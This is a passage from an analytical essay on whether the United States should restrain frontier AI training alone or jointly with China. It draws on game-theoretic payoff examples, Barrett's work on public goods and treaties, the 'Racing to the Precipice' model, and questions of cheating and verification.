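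The size of the lead also depends on what one measures. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow American work closely. The lead looks longer when measured by training compute. The largest released Chinese models have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer would need almost three years to make up that difference. Chinese companies seem to be much closer than that, probably in part because they learn from American models and research. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026.

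If followers depend on the leader, a pause by the leader would slow them too, and the 2 percent figure would be too low for the United States. In the example, acting alone is worthwhile only if it cuts global harm by at least 16.7 percent, since 30 percent of 16.7 is 5. That is more than half of what joint restraint achieves. But the more one country can achieve alone, the more tempting it is for others to leave restraint to that country. If one power's restraint brought the other a benefit of 5 at no cost, the other would prefer that to the 4 it would get from joint restraint.

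The estimate for joint restraint could also be too high. If a third country kept training models, or if researchers subject to the ban moved there, a limit on the two powers would reduce harm by less than 30 percent. At a cost of 5, each power would do better by defecting once the reduction fell below 18.7 percent. A government can therefore reasonably refuse the agreement if it doubts that other countries will be covered, even if it trusts its main rival.

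A power's share of the harm is partly a matter of judgement. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so 30 percent is not far off if the harm is mostly economic. But it has only about 4 percent of the world's people. If the main danger is that everyone dies, and the analyst counts lives, the United States would gain 1.2 from joint restraint, and China, with about 17 percent of the population, would gain 5.1. The United States would then not think it worthwhile to give up 5, although the world as a whole would gain three times what the two powers gave up.

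### Which kind of problem is it?

The economist Scott Barrett's work on global public goods explains some of the disagreement. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped provide them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes them partly by whose effort counts. A single country could deflect an asteroid and save everyone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did the least, because the disease could spread again from any place where it survived. Slowing climate change depends on all countries' total emissions.

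People who disagree about acting alone on AI may have different cases in mind. Scher and colleagues fear that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, which makes AI like smallpox. Restraint by one country then achieves little, and the 2 percent looks about right. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI might think that the total number of capable models matters, which makes AI more like climate change. One country's restraint would then help roughly in proportion to its share of those models. Safety research resembles the asteroid, because if one country published a reliable way to control advanced AI, everyone could use it. A government can sensibly fund that research alone even if pausing alone would be unwise.

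Barrett also modeled environmental treaties that no outside authority can make countries join or stay in, in his 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He found that when cooperation would bring large gains over acting separately, such a treaty could hold only a few members, because each country was tempted to enjoy the benefits without contributing. This is discouraging for a universal compute limit, although two powers with most of the world's AI chips would need fewer partners than climate negotiators do. Trade penalties can change the result. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave them a reason to join besides protecting the ozone layer. The MIRI draft's ban on selling AI chips to non-parties could work similarly.

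### Races and narrow leads

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team decides how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The first to finish builds a transformative AI, and the less it spent on safety, the more likely a disaster is. Teams also differ in how much they dislike losing, from being just as happy if a rival succeeds safely to considering a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

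When there are two teams and each knows the other's ability, the result is fairly simple. Let s be the leader's chance of avoiding disaster, Δ its lead, and e the enmity between the teams, from 0 to 1. The lead is on the same scale as safety, so a leader with Δ = 1 could take every precaution and still finish first. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to cut its own chance of avoiding disaster to just under s − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

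(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or complete safety if that is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 60 percent. With the same lead, it falls to 30 percent if the teams are complete enemies (e = 1).

This gives the United States a reason to protect its lead, which it can use to take precautions. A pause that let China catch up, without making American models safer, would increase the danger. But in the model, export controls could also increase the danger. Suppose they raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 60 to 50 percent, even though the controls had widened the lead as American officials wanted. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, so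 the model can't show whether export controls have had this effect.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger generally increases as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would both receive everything inspectors collected. That information would reassure them while the limit lasted, but if the agreement collapsed, they would race again, each knowing almost exactly how advanced the other's AI was. However, the teams in the model can't make binding promises, so the model describes a world without a limit better than a world with one.

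### Moving first

Speed is the best argument for a country acting alone. The American chip rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and China's registration requirement applied from the day it was announced. Even the faster treaty procedures take about a year to change a technical list. If a dangerous training run were a few months away, only the government of the country where it was planned to take place could lawfully stop it in time.

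One country can also set an example. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and within three years the two countries had signed a treaty banning them. AI has a smaller precedent. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold first appeared in an American executive order in 2023, and China's Commerce Ministry said it had looked at international practice when it drafted its export controls. However, it is much easier to copy another country's threshold than to follow it in giving up a capability.

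Chip controls also give the United States leverage over data centres abroad, which could later help enforce a joint limit. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud companies must verify where its chips are. International inspectors would need the same information.

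The leverage is limited because buyers look for other routes, as Gomes warns. For example, American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.

### Would joint restraint favour cheaters?

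The example leaves out any reward for being ahead, which is what American critics of a joint limit worry about most. Suppose that secretly training a better model while the other power kept its promise was worth an extra 10. At a cost of 5, the cheater would get 10.6 instead of 4. Suppose also that if the other power discovered the cheating in time, the agreement would end and neither side would gain anything. Cheating would then be worse than complying once the chance of discovery exceeded about 62 percent. If the better model were worth an extra 50, that threshold would rise to 92 percent. A government that places a higher value on the lead will therefore want verification that is closer to perfect.

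The biological weapons treaty shows that the worry about cheating is reasonable. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Critics can add that cheating would be harder to hide in the United States, where journalists and former employees can speak more freely than in China. A joint limit with poor verification could then bind the United States more tightly than China.

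This is a better argument for strong inspections than for having no agreement. A rival that has promised nothing can train in secret without breaking any commitment, and it has no duty to admit inspectors. The Soviet programme would probably have been just as dangerous without a treaty, since the United States had already given up its own weapons. But the argument counts against signing first and arranging inspections later, because a government that believed its rival's promise might spend less on intelligence and its own defences.

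The table compares the two kinds of analysis. The times under leakage are Scher and colleagues' estimates.

| | One government deciding alone | Several governments deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect its own people and, often, its lead | Reduce the danger to all members |
| Authority | Its own laws, which can take effect within days | Each member's consent, then the voting rule they agree on |
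| Costs | It counts its own and can ignore those of foreigners | Members count one another's, but may ignore those of outsiders |
| Leakage | Developers abroad continue; an American pause buys about six months | Non-parties and cheaters continue; a US-China pause without global enforcement buys a couple of years |
| Proof of compliance | It has to satisfy only its own officials and courts | It has to satisfy rivals, so inspectors or intelligence services must be able to check |
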